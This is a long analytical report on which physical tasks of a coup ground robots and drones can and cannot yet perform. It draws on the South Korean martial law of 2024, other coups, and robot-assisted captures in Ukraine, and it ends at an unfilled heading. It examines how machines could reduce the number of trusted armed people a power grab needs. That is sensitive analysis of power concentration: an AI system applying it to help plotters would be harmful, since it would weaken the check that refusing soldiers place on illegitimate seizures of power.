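# Physical tasks in a seizure of power that robots cannot yet perform

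## What a seizure of power requires on the ground

A coup is an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove or replace those who govern. The largest global register, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* (2026), lists 1,161 coup events between 1945 and early 2026, of which 472 succeeded, 408 failed once under way, and 281 never got past the planning stage. The politics differ, but the physical work changes little. Armed people, any of whom can refuse to take part, detain the leaders, hold certain buildings, stop traffic on certain roads and keep crowds off the streets.

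Militaries now use machines for some of the work soldiers do. How much of a coup's physical work could machines do, and how many armed people would the plotters still have to trust?

### Coups, self-coups and their neighbours

The definition above follows *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), a standard reference in political science. After comparing 14 earlier datasets, Powell and Thyne defined a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by members of the state apparatus, in uniform or not, to unseat the chief executive. An attempt counts even if nobody dies. It succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet hardliners who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed by that rule.

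A takeover carried out mainly by foreigners is an invasion rather than a coup, as when Tanzania's army drove Idi Amin from power in Uganda in 1979. The overthrow of Iran's prime minister Mohammad Mosaddeq in 1953 was a coup because Iranians carried it out, even though it would probably not have happened without the CIA. An assassination counts only if it is part of a conspiracy inside the state to take over the government, as with the killing of King Faisal II of Iraq in 1958. The Cline Center also counts attempts by people outside the government, so its totals aren't directly comparable with those of Powell and Thyne.

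In a self-coup, a sitting leader uses force or illegal orders to escape the limits on the office. Powell and Thyne removed 52 such events from their list because the leader made the attempt. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) identified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, plus 90 candidates that did not fully meet the criteria. Self-coups differ from the gradual erosion of checks mainly in speed. A leader who erodes checks gradually takes small, more or less legal steps, such as packing a court one year and rewriting the election law the next. Goldsmith treats gradual erosion as a different phenomenon but says that the two overlap.

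A self-coup also involves force. The definition by the political scientist David Pion-Berlin and co-authors, which appears in TheCollector's *The Rise of the Autogolpe and Why These Inside Coups Succeed*, covers cases where a chief executive "coercively interferes with or shuts down" another branch of government. Soldiers patrolled Lima during Peru's self-coup of 1992, whereas eroding democracy through votes and appointments requires no troops on the street. A leader attempting a self-coup also has an advantage over a colonel attempting a coup, because the leader's office already carries command of the armed forces and any machines they own.

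### Four tasks and their purposes

Detaining leaders keeps them from giving lawful orders to people who would obey. A president in custody can't rally the army or go on television to deny having resigned. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, examined 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that capturing the leader significantly raised the likelihood of success. In a self-coup, those detained are more likely to be legislators, judges or opposition figures.

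Holding the buildings from which a government gives orders and speaks to the public lets the plotters use them and keeps the government out. People also tend to assume that whoever occupies the parliament or the palace is in charge.

Checkpoints slow down the guards, soldiers and police who defend the existing government, and make it harder for wanted people to leave.

Controlling crowds means keeping civilians from undoing what the other tasks have achieved. A large enough crowd can surround a building or block a road, and it forces the soldiers facing it to decide what they are willing to do.

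Keeping the rest of the armed forces from stepping in is a larger achievement for a coup than seizing a few buildings and arresting some politicians. The strategist Edward Luttwak, whose book on coups first appeared in 1968, warns that these visible acts only appear to shatter a government. Some of the work of keeping other forces out happens before the first vehicle moves. The rest depends on what other armed people conclude as they watch, which is why political scientists call this stage a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to choose.

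### Why speed takes people

*Coup d'État* (Luttwak, 2016, revised edition) is a handbook, and its publisher says the original edition inspired anti-coup precautions around the world. Its argument about time, in the chapter *The Strategy of the Coup d'État*, is the most relevant part here.

Plotters are weaker than the state they attack, but at first most of the people who could stop them do nothing. Some are waiting to see who wins, and others would resist at once but need time to gather and move. As the hours pass, the plotters' political leanings become clear, their opponents find each other, and resistance in one place encourages resistance elsewhere. The plotters must therefore carry out their separate operations at almost the same time.

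A small group could perhaps do all the jobs in turn over a week, but doing them all in one night takes a separate team for each place. The plot therefore needs many armed, trained people, and Luttwak concludes that they can usually come only from the state's own armed forces. He considers party militias as a substitute and finds that they lost almost every time they fought the state's forces, as Hitler's Brownshirts did in Munich in 1923.

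If this is right, the number of people a coup needs depends more on how many tasks must happen at once than on how hard each task is. A robot that does one soldier's job but needs its own operator would reduce that number very little, while a system that let one operator work in six places at once would reduce it a lot.

Every extra person also adds risk to the plot. An officer may refuse an order to block a road. A sergeant may tell a spouse, a friend or a superior beforehand. A unit may defect to the government with its weapons. If, for illustration, each participant independently had a 1 percent chance of refusing or talking, the chance that none of $n$ people did so would be $0.99^n$, or about 60 percent for 50 people, 13 percent for 200, and less than 1 percent for 500.

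Real plots are more complicated, but the direction of the effect is the same. Soldiers take cues from each other, so refusals cluster, and a battalion commander's refusal matters more than a private's. Generals can also reduce the risk of a leak by ordering troops out without telling them the purpose of the operation, though the troops may still refuse once they see whom they have come to arrest.

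The 281 failed conspiracies in the Cline Center's register, nearly a quarter of its entries, are weak evidence that leaks stop coups. A plot can fail for reasons other than betrayal, and governments sometimes invent plots to justify arrests, which is partly why Powell and Thyne exclude plots. Individual cases show more clearly how people can stop a coup. In 1917 the Russian railway workers' union did much to defeat General Lavr Kornilov's march on Petrograd without needing weapons, by refusing to run the trains that were to carry his soldiers.

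A government's survival can depend on a single unit, as it did in Niger. ADF Magazine recounts that the presidential guard put down a coup attempt in March 2021, two days before Mohamed Bazoum's inauguration. In July 2023 the same guard, under the same general, Abdourahamane Tchiani, detained Bazoum in his home and deposed him. The number of people needed for a coup protects a government only if enough of them are willing to refuse.

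In this report, a "trusted armed participant" is anyone who has or controls weapons and could stop an attempted seizure of power by refusing to take part or leaking the plan. The definition includes people who control weapons because the weapons may be machines.

### The machines

A ground robot, which military sources call an unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), moves on wheels, tracks or legs. Ukraine uses more of them in combat conditions than were used in any previous war, mostly to bring up supplies and carry out the wounded, and sometimes to fight. They completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). In August alone they completed over 25,000, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* (2026), more than triple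 the monthly average for the first quarter.

An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera. Both armies in Ukraine use it mainly as a guided bomb.

A remote weapon station is a gun on a motorised mount that an operator aims and fires from elsewhere. The operator may be sitting a metre below the gun in an armoured vehicle or, if the gun is on a ground robot, in a cellar several kilometres away.

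Humanoid robots, which have arms, hands and usually legs, are relevant because government buildings have stairs and door handles made for people. Their limited abilities are currently a bigger obstacle than their price. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites a rough estimate of $18 an hour to run one, which might fall below $1 with mass production. It also states that robots need significant technical progress before they match people at all tasks.

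### Unmanned, remotely operated, autonomous

Reports about these machines use "unmanned", "remote" and "autonomous" loosely, and the differences decide how many people a plot would need.

An attack with no soldiers on the spot can still need many people elsewhere. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that these systems were remote-controlled and took many people to run. In 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that machines had captured a Russian position without infantry, and that the Russians there had surrendered. But when Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots at Russian lines near Lyman that autumn, Russian drones defeated them, according to Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026).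 Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* (2026) lists automatic grenade launchers, anti-tank weapons and explosive charges among the robots' loads.

"Remotely operated" means that a person at a distance drives or fires the machine over a radio, satellite or cable link. An "unmanned" aircraft may have a human crew guiding it through every step of its mission, as War on the Rocks points out. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts three to six people behind a single first-person-view (FPV) drone strike: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides to attack. Most remotely operated machines crash, drift or stop if their link is cut.

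"Autonomous" means able to carry out a stated task, such as driving a route, without a person steering, so any claim of autonomy needs to name the task. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, describes a ground robot that drove almost 20 kilometres by itself along a route its unit had scanned beforehand, while the crew watched for mines and Russian drones. A few days later, Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, reported a longer operation that the manufacturer calls a world first. Both robots drove autonomously, but this is not evidence that either could decide whom to shoot, let alone whom to let through a roadblock.

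The US Defense Department uses a narrower test for weapons, calling one autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what the term means, and conflicting assessments of the war in Ukraine support that complaint. In 2025 CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found no real autonomy on the battlefield. By April 2026 Bondar (2026), also at CSIS, judged that Russia had likely fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Intercepted examples lacked the parts an operator would need to control them, and the drones appeared to choose their own targets. *Defining Autonomy*, published later that year, calls the V2U fully autonomous but says in the same passage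 that no one has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy.

These statements may be compatible because finding a target and crashing into it is a narrow task. Russia also kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties. So a machine can already attack without a remote operator if its owner tolerates the mistakes. But none of the four tasks of a coup consists of crashing into a target, and plotters who want a president to sign a resignation need the president alive.

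### Three questions for each task

We can ask of each of the four tasks what the machine does alone, what a distant operator does, and what someone must still do on the spot. In an FPV strike, a drone with the newest guidance modules can fly the last stretch by itself. This raises the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, according to CSIS figures reported by The Decoder, so one or two drones do the work of eight or nine. People at a distance fly the drone the rest of the way and decide to attack, and nobody has to be near the target.

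Someone has to stand next to the drone and fit the explosive before it takes off. That engineer and the pilot are both far from the target, but either can refuse to take part or reveal the plot, so a count of soldiers on the street will miss people who matter just as much. Automation also changes who can do the job. CSIS found that troops learn to use the new systems in half an hour to a day. Plotters could then choose operators for loyalty and worry less about skill, even if they needed as many of them as before.

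Forethought argues that AI far beyond today's could let a leader replace soldiers altogether and so end the dependence on other people that has limited even dictators. For the machines of late 2026, the narrower question is whether robots would remove the need for trusted armed participants or only make a leader depend less on the soldiers at the door and the roadblock and more on the operators, the technicians who load and repair the machines, the officers who release them, and whoever controls the software and the radio links. Governments have relied on this dependence as a protection without having to design it, and they would lose that protection if the dependence disappeared. If it only shifted, the protection would rest with different and perhaps fewer people, and few laws or military traditions have developed with them in mind.

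## How many soldiers past coups used, and for which jobs

At 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, the country's parliament. The Assembly can end martial law by majority vote, and it voted to do so at 1:03 a.m. The troops withdrew soon afterwards. In February 2026 a Seoul court found that Yoon had meant to paralyse the Assembly and sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection (Connor, 2026, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*). If that finding is right, the episode was a self-coup. Yoon has appealed and says he wanted to alert the public to a national crisis.

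This is the best documented case for counting the people involved and matching them to jobs. Lawmakers questioned the commanders within days, prosecutors reconstructed the night's phone calls, and courts have since tested much of that account.

### Three counts of one night

On 11 December 2024 the Defence Ministry told a lawmaker's office that 1,191 soldiers had been mobilised under martial law. The Asia Business Daily's *More than 1,000 Soldiers Mobilized Under 'Emergency Martial Law'* breaks that count down by unit. The jobs shown for the 1st and 9th brigades and the 707th come from the testimony of Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces.

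| Unit | Soldiers | Job or detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1st Airborne Special Forces Brigade | 277 | Blockade of parliament, removal of lawmakers |
| 3rd Airborne Special Forces Brigade | 231 | No job listed |
| 9th Airborne Special Forces Brigade | 211 | Blockade of parliament, removal of lawmakers |
| Capital Defense Command | 211 | 48 entered the grounds of parliament |
| 707th Special Mission Group | 197 | Same orders as the 1st and 9th; 15 controlled access to the building |
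| Defense Counterintelligence Command | 49 | Arrest team |
| Defense Intelligence Command | 8 | No job listed |
| HID, a unit trained to infiltrate North Korea | 7 | No job listed |

Special forces supplied 916 of the 1,191, or 77 percent.

The ministry later put the number at about 1,500 and said it was still checking the details, according to The Korea Times' *Some 1,500 troops mobilized for Dec. 3 martial law operations*. Much of the increase probably comes from including people from the ministry itself and the Army, neither of which is on the earlier list.

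When prosecutors indicted the former defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, at the end of December, they counted over 4,700 soldiers and police, The Asia Business Daily reported. Subtracting the ministry's count of 1,500 soldiers leaves roughly 3,200 police officers, about two thirds of the total. An opposition lawmaker claimed that two more airborne brigades were preparing to move to Seoul. If so, Yoon could have called on a larger force than any of these counts.

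The number of soldiers who reached parliament is harder to establish. The Assembly's secretary general estimated that 280 got into the grounds, about 230 in 24 helicopter flights and 50 over the fence. For the Capital Defense Command alone, the ministry counted 48 soldiers inside the grounds. The unit's commander, Lee Jin-woo, told prosecutors the number was about 40, according to The Korea Times' *Yoon gave specific orders for martial law arrests, says army commander*. But the prosecutors said 212 of his soldiers entered. They may have used the number Lee sent, while Lee and the ministry counted those who got in.

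Prosecutors say about 15 soldiers of the 707th climbed into the main building through two broken windows, and 38 from the 1st Airborne forced their way in through a rear entrance. These roughly 53 soldiers were about one in 90 of the 4,700.

### What the groups were there to do

The police had the job that took the most people, which was closing off the Assembly. Twenty minutes after the declaration, their commanders sent six riot squads to the entrances to keep everyone out. At 11:06 p.m. the police began letting in lawmakers and people with passes. At 11:37, after a call from the general whom Yoon had made martial law commander, they closed the entrances again, this time with 28 riot squads, 168 police buses and 56 command vehicles.

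A bus parked across a gate blocks it even if the driver disagrees with the order. But within 50 minutes the police twice changed the rule on who could pass, and someone had to apply each new rule to the people at the gate. For the half hour between the two changes, lawmakers could walk in to vote.

The Defense Counterintelligence Command, the military's internal security agency, had the job of detaining politicians. Its commander, Yeo In-hyung, ordered his investigators to arrest 14 people and take them to a bunker belonging to the Capital Defense Command. The 14 included the speaker of the Assembly, Woo Won-shik, and the opposition leader Lee Jae-myung, who is now president. Daily Sabah's *Ex-South Korean President Yoon gets life sentence for insurrection* reported that Kim Yong-hyun's conviction covers the arrest order.

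The command formed about ten arrest squads. If the 49 people on the ministry's list filled them all, each squad had about five members, and there were three or four people for each of the 14 targets. Yeo asked the police for 100 investigators and for help in tracking down the targets, and he asked the Defence Ministry's investigation headquarters for another 100 people. With all of them, he would have had nearly 18 people per target. At 12:38 a.m., as the vote approached, his investigation chief told every squad to go after just three of the targets, but they caught none of the three.

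The plan for the National Election Commission needed fewer people per target. The Defense Intelligence Command assigned 36 agents to bind and mask about 30 election officials and take them to the same bunker. Officials at a known workplace are probably easier to find than politicians on the move. The ministry's list has only 15 people from military intelligence, including the HID agents, perhaps because the ministry counted those who went out, while the prosecutors counted everyone with an assignment. Other troops went to the commission's offices to seize its servers, and some went to an opinion polling agency.

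By midnight, the most important job was removing lawmakers from the chamber, but there were too few soldiers to do it. Lee Jin-woo told prosecutors that Yoon phoned him several times and ordered him to have four soldiers drag out each lawmaker. Yoon's lawyers deny that he used such words. At four soldiers per lawmaker, the 53 soldiers in the building could have carried out 13 lawmakers at a time, while 190 were gathering to vote. Lee asked his subordinates whether they could do it. With a crowd outside and barricades at the doors, they told him, "It's hard enough to even enter, we can't do it."

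### The same parliament in 1980

Nine days later, Yoon defended his actions on television, arguing that nobody could occupy so large a building for long with fewer than 300 troops, so he could not have meant to shut the Assembly down. The Asia Business Daily's *Comparing Martial Law and Troop Deployment to the National Assembly in 1980* checked this argument against a 1997 Supreme Court ruling. At about 1:45 a.m. on 18 May 1980, 98 soldiers serving the military strongman Chun Doo-hwan occupied the same building with eight light armoured vehicles and four tanks. The soldiers were three officers and 95 men from one infantry company. They turned lawmakers away, and the Assembly stopped functioning.

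In 1980, 98 soldiers did what about 280 could not do in 2024, even though the 280 were mostly elite troops and had thousands of police around them. The newspaper attributes the difference to command, because the 1980 company had its field commanders with it, while Yoon said the 2024 troops had none. Command can't be the whole explanation, since a court later found that the head of the 707th had directed the blockade on the spot.

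Weapons may have mattered too. The soldiers in 2024 carried submachine guns, but reportedly only commanders had live rounds. Kwak says he also banned blanks and tasers.

 

Timing probably mattered more than either. Chun had controlled the army since a mutiny in December 1979, and his soldiers arrived in the middle of the night, when the chamber was probably empty. They had to keep people out of the building. In 2024 lawmakers were already inside when the first helicopter landed, 81 minutes after the declaration. Yoon's soldiers had to remove them, which takes far more soldiers than blocking the entrances.

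The figure of 98 also covers only the soldiers at one address, while the army was enforcing martial law across the whole country. It is therefore comparable to the 280 at the Assembly, not to the 1,500 or the 4,700.

### Larger and smaller coups

Turkey's failed coup of 15 July 2016 was bigger. The Turkish General Staff counted 8,651 participants, 1.5 percent of the armed forces, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Military says 8,651 soldiers participated in Turkey's coup attempt*. They included 1,214 cadets and 1,676 rank-and-file soldiers, who in Turkey are mostly conscripts. The plotters had 35 planes, 37 helicopters, three ships and 246 armoured vehicles, but 3,992 light weapons, fewer than one for every two participants.

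Time's *How to Seize a Country*, a review of Luttwak's handbook, gives figures for two older coups. About 3,500 men from an army of 600,000 put General Park Chung-hee in power in South Korea in 1961. In Ghana, 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah in 1966. Nkrumah was travelling in Asia, so the soldiers did not have to detain him.

By most accounts, about 4,000 Soviet troops were sent into Moscow in August 1991, with several hundred tanks. In Liberia in April 1980, the usual account is that only 17 enlisted men, led by Master Sergeant Samuel Doe, entered the presidential mansion and killed President William Tolbert, after which Doe ruled for ten years.

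| Attempt | People | Share of the armed forces | Main jobs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey 2016 | 8,651 | 1.5% | Closing bridges, seizing headquarters, capturing the president | Failed overnight |
| South Korea 2024 | About 1,500 soldiers; over 4,700 with police | About 0.3%, soldiers only | Sealing off parliament, detaining politicians and election officials | Failed within hours |
| Soviet Union 1991 | About 4,000 | About 0.1% | Occupying central Moscow | Collapsed after three days |
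| South Korea 1961 | About 3,500 | 0.6% | Seizing government buildings in Seoul | Succeeded |
| Ghana 1966 | About 500 | 5% | Seizing the capital | Succeeded |
| South Korea 1980 | 98, at parliament only | Not comparable | Occupying parliament | Succeeded |
| Liberia 1980 | 17 | Under 1% | Killing the president at his residence | Succeeded |

### Does a larger force win?

The smaller forces did better. Excluding the 98 soldiers of 1980, the three successes involved 17, 500 and 3,500 people. Two of the three failures involved more than 3,500, and so did the third, South Korea in 2024, if police are included.

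The pattern nearly reverses when the plotters' troops are measured as a share of the armed forces. Ghana's plotters had the largest share and won, and the Soviet plotters had the smallest and lost. Turkey doesn't fit, since 1.5 percent of the forces failed there while 0.6 percent had been enough in Seoul in 1961. Six cases can't establish a rule when the result depends on which measure is used.

These cases are also a biased sample. A tiny coup that succeeds becomes famous, while one that fails may end in a few arrests and no record of how many people took part. Plotters who expect resistance also have reason to bring more people, so a large force can be a sign of a hard task as much as a cause of success. In the Korean case, poor preparation may explain more of the failure than troop numbers do. The trial court found the measures too crude to support the prosecutors' claim that Yoon had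 prepared for about a year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Insurrection Ringleader' Yoon Gets Life in First Trial*.

What the cases do rule out is a fixed minimum in the thousands, since 17 people overthrew the government of Liberia.

These figures are reliable to little more than an order of magnitude. The Turkish General Staff published its count 12 days after the coup and had an interest in showing that the plotters were a small minority. At about the same time, the interior minister said that the authorities had detained 10,012 soldiers, which is 1,361 more than the General Staff's total of participants. Some of those detained may have been innocent, and others may have belonged to the plot without leaving their barracks. The equipment count is also uncertain, because Bianet includes the plotters' 74 tanks among the 246 armoured vehicles, whereas Hürriyet Daily News lists them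 separately. The figures for Ghana and for South Korea in 1961 are round numbers with no breakdown by unit.

### Who knew beforehand

A headcount includes both people who knew the plan, and could have leaked it, and people who only had to obey orders on the night. The Korean investigations make it possible to roughly separate the two groups.

At least eight people appear to have known in advance that martial law was coming. Yeo had met Yoon and Kim Yong-hyun several times to discuss how to carry out the plan. Lee Jin-woo wrote a memo the day before about sending a counter-terrorism unit to seal off the Assembly, according to *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년* (최, 2026). Moon Sang-ho, the head of military intelligence, planned the election commission operation with Noh Sang-won, a retired general who had once held the same post. According to prosecutors, Moon and Noh told two intelligence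 colonels about the coming martial law on 1 December.

Eight people out of 4,700 is about one in 600. The true number is probably higher, because investigators find only what they can document, and the 36 agents chosen to seize election officials may have known or guessed why. But even if all 36 knew, the total would be 44 people, less than 1 percent of the 4,700.

Counting by the criminal verdicts gives a different number, because the courts did not require advance knowledge of the plan. In Yoon's trial, the judges held that a commander who followed orders was still guilty if he at least implicitly recognised them as part of an insurrection and carried out a core task anyway. Park An-su, the army chief whom Yoon made martial law commander that night, was sentenced to ten years in prison even though the court found too little evidence that he had helped prepare the plan.

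| First-instance ruling, 2026 | Convicted | Acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | Yoon (life), Kim Yong-hyun (30 years), Noh (18 years) and three police or security chiefs | 2 |
| 27 August | Five officers who led troops or arrest operations (5 to 12 years) | 2 |
| 21 September | Yeo (18 years), Lee Jin-woo (15), Moon (12), Park (10), Kwak (9) | 0 |
| 30 October | None | 8 |

All 12 acquittals depended on what the defendants knew or intended. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* explains that the two men acquitted in February were cleared because the evidence did not show that they had recognised and agreed to the unconstitutional aim. Financial News' *Kim Hyun-tae, former 707th Special Mission Group commander, sentenced to 12 years* (2026) reported similar reasoning in August about an officer who helped secure the election commission's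 server room.

The October case shows that even senior officers may know little of the plan. Prosecutors accused two brigadier generals of taking instructions from a retired intelligence commander at a burger restaurant six hours before the declaration. The court acquitted both, finding that they seemed unaware of any specific plan, according to The Korea Herald's *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint* (2026). The court also acquitted six other former officers charged over sending troops to the Assembly and elsewhere.

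Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling* (2026) reports that in November the Supreme Court found the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, guilty of taking part for pressing ministers to sign the decree after the declaration, but not for helping to summon them before it. The judges sent the case back to a lower court.

Some of these findings may still change, because the appeal ruling on Yoon's insurrection conviction is due on 26 January 2027. Prosecutors want the death penalty, according to the journalist Yoon Min-sik, who also gives the ruling date (*Appellate ruling for Yoon Suk Yeol's insurrection to be made*, 2026).

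According to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026), an appeals court sentenced Yoon to 23 years on 4 December 2026 for ordering drone flights into North Korea before he declared martial law, hoping to provoke a response that would give him a pretext. The drones carried no crew, but the order still went to a military unit with a human commander, who received a suspended sentence.

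Guesses about how many people knew of the plan are rougher for the other coups. In Turkey, conscripts and cadets made up a third of the participants, and many of them later said they had thought they were on an exercise. An unknown number of the other 5,761 knew about the plan. In Liberia, all 17 presumably knew. The Korean attempt involved more than 250 times as many people as the Liberian one, but its leaders may have had to trust about the same number with the secret.

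Soldiers who hadn't been told the plan could still hold back once they arrived. The court that convicted Lee Jin-woo noted that his troops used no direct force at the Assembly, which it credited partly to citizens' resistance and partly to field commanders and soldiers who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Replacing one of those soldiers with a robot would have removed someone who could hold back on seeing the building and the people inside. It would have done little to keep the plan secret, because the soldier hadn't known it.

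## Detaining leaders

The South Korean arrest squads of December 2024 never handcuffed anyone. To detain a leader, captors have to find the person, get past the guards, confirm the person's identity, restrain them, move them, and keep them alive and secure for days. As of late 2026, machines and people would divide that work roughly as follows.

| Part of a detention | What a machine does alone | What a distant operator does | What someone must do on the spot |
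|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Picks out a face on a camera feed | Watches the feeds, judges where the leader will be | Usually supplies inside knowledge |
| Getting past guards | Travels a set route, tracks a chosen target | Fires, or gives orders through a loudspeaker | Searches rooms, or opens the door from inside |
| Identifying | Compares a face with photographs | Confirms the match | Little, unless the person hides |
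| Restraining | Nothing reliable | Corners or briefly pins a person | Searches and handcuffs the prisoner |
| Moving | Carries a load along a prepared route | Leads a prisoner who is willing to walk | Puts an unwilling prisoner into a vehicle |
| Keeping for days | Locks doors, raises an alarm | Watches cameras, talks to the prisoner | Brings food and medicine, deals with illness and escape attempts |

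### Finding the leader and getting past the guards

On 3 January 2026, US forces seized President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela and his wife, Cilia Flores, in Caracas. The operation gives some idea of what it takes to capture a guarded head of state from outside the country, though it was not a coup. More than 150 aircraft took part, including stealth fighters and bombers, Kinnard and Price reported in *More than 150 U.S. military aircraft were used in the operation* (2026). According to Breaking Defense (2026), they took off from 20 bases. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that drones were among them.

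Finding Maduro took much longer than seizing him. The CIA had placed a team in Caracas months earlier, according to The Washington Times (2026), and by early December the intelligence agencies knew Maduro's daily habits and the names of his pets. President Trump gave the order at 10:46 p.m. Washington time. Two and a quarter hours later, helicopters came under fire as they approached Maduro's compound. The Boston Globe's *Inside the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026) reports that the helicopters carried soldiers from Delta Force, an elite army unit. The soldiers stormed the house, and US forces then held Maduro and his wife on a Navy ship. Trump said no Americans died, according to Task & Purpose's *Delta Force, other special operations soldiers carried out Venezuela raid*. Cuba, which had supplied some of Maduro's protection, said 32 of its people were killed.

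The United States had plenty of drones and good reason to keep its soldiers away from gunfire, but it sent people into the house because it wanted to capture Maduro alive and put him on trial.

A coup from inside the state usually needs a much smaller operation. The guards who detained Mohamed Bazoum in Niger in 2023 already worked at his residence, knew where he slept and what he looked like, and controlled the doors. Machines would therefore reduce the number of people a plotter needs at this stage only if they could outperform a few disloyal guards, which is much harder than outperforming 150 aircraft.

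Armed robots could fight guards who stay loyal, but a gun battle would warn everyone else in the capital and might kill the person the plotters came for. Robots are also weak indoors. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear urban buildings.

Machines could help more with the search for leaders. The commander of the Korean squads had to ask the police to help find his targets, and software searching phone and camera records might have done much of that work. Someone with access to the records would still have had to hand them over, and could have refused without having to face soldiers.

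### Surrenders to robots and drones

The nearest thing to a detention by machine happened in Ukraine's Kharkiv region in the summer of 2025. The 3rd Separate Assault Brigade attacked a Russian dugout with an FPV drone and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines, which held just over 20 kilograms of explosive. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reports that when a second robot approached, two surviving soldiers held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender. A pilot flew a small reconnaissance drone down to them and signalled them to follow it. They followed it towards the Ukrainian lines and lay down on the ground.

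The brigade announced the operation on 9 July with the words "No infantry, no casualties", according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces use ground robots to seize enemy position, capture Russian soldiers*. Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won't* (2026) reports that President Zelenskyy was referring to this operation when he announced in 2026 that machines had captured a position.

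The assault can fairly be described as involving "no infantry," but people made the arrest. The drone pilot told Naber (2025), in *Why Ukraine Remains the World's Most Innovative War Machine*, "Our comrades put them face down on the ground and took them." Infantry then moved in to secure the position.

The operators' commander told Naber that the mission was to destroy the shelter with the enemy inside it, so they had not set out to capture anyone.

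In January 2026 three more Russians surrendered near Lyman, this time to the Droid TW-7.62, a ground robot armed with a machine gun. Footage from its manufacturer, DevDroid, shows the men approaching one by one, removing their gear and lying down beside the robot. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* (2026) calls the robot autonomous. Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers* calls it remotely operated, which better fits DevDroid's description of software that finds and tracks targets while a person supervises from a distance.

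Neither account says who collected the three men. DevDroid said the "exchange fund", the prisoners Ukraine can trade for its own, had grown, so Ukrainian soldiers must have taken the three men at some point. *Ukrainian Drone Units Forced Over 100 Russian Soldiers to Surrender This Winter* (Khomenko, 2026) lists the case among those in which operators kept watch until ground forces could take custody. Ukraine's defence minister gave the total of more than 100.

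The same division of labour appears at a larger scale. In the autumn of 2026 Ukraine said that an operation using ground robots, some dropped more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines, had led to the capture of over 250 soldiers. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) describes a video of the prisoners walking in single file under close human guard. Some of the prisoners said they had been eating bark and grass. CNN could not verify the video or the number.

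*The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023), by two American professors of military law, considers whether a person can be a drone's prisoner. It argues that the operator has a degree of "constructive, if not physical, control", much like a lone infantryman who goes out to meet a group of surrendering soldiers and walks them back. The comparison works because the soldiers are willing to come. The paper accepts that an unarmed drone may be unable to stop an escape, and that a force with only drones would struggle to feed, shelter and treat its prisoners.

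Armed robots have also helped persuade people who were fighting back to surrender. A robot platoon commander in Ukraine's 131st Separate Reconnaissance Battalion described one case to the broadcaster 24 Kanal in *Кричали так, що було чути далеко* (2026). His unit was searching a settlement for hidden Russians. It used robots to reduce the risk to patrols, but soldiers on foot did most of the work, and the Russians killed one of them. After five to seven minutes of fire from drones and a robot's machine gun, four or five Russians shouted that they wanted to surrender. A patrol was close enough to talk to them. The operation took almost a day.

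In Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026), another soldier from that battalion described what may be the same capture. The Russians heard a machine gun and gave up, unaware that no one was behind it, and the soldiers following the robot took them prisoner. The machine gun would presumably have frightened them in human hands too.

### Why a leader is a different prisoner

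A soldier in a wrecked dugout has just seen what one robot did and can see another coming. No one is on the way to help him. If he surrenders, he will probably live, and he may go home in a prisoner exchange.

A president at home has walls, guards and a telephone, and can reasonably hope that loyal troops will arrive within hours. Stalling is therefore sensible, and it uses up time the plotters badly need. A locked door is enough to start the delay, because someone then has to break it down and search the rooms.

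The robot's threat is also less believable. The Russians near Kharkiv had good reason to believe the threat, because the operator was about to blow them up. A president who knows that the plotters need a signature can guess that the operator has orders not to shoot. The threat is more believable to the president's guards, whom the plotters don't need alive. Armed robots might therefore be better at making guards stand aside than at making a leader walk out, though guards who expect reinforcements also have a reason to stall.

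### Restraining someone who resists

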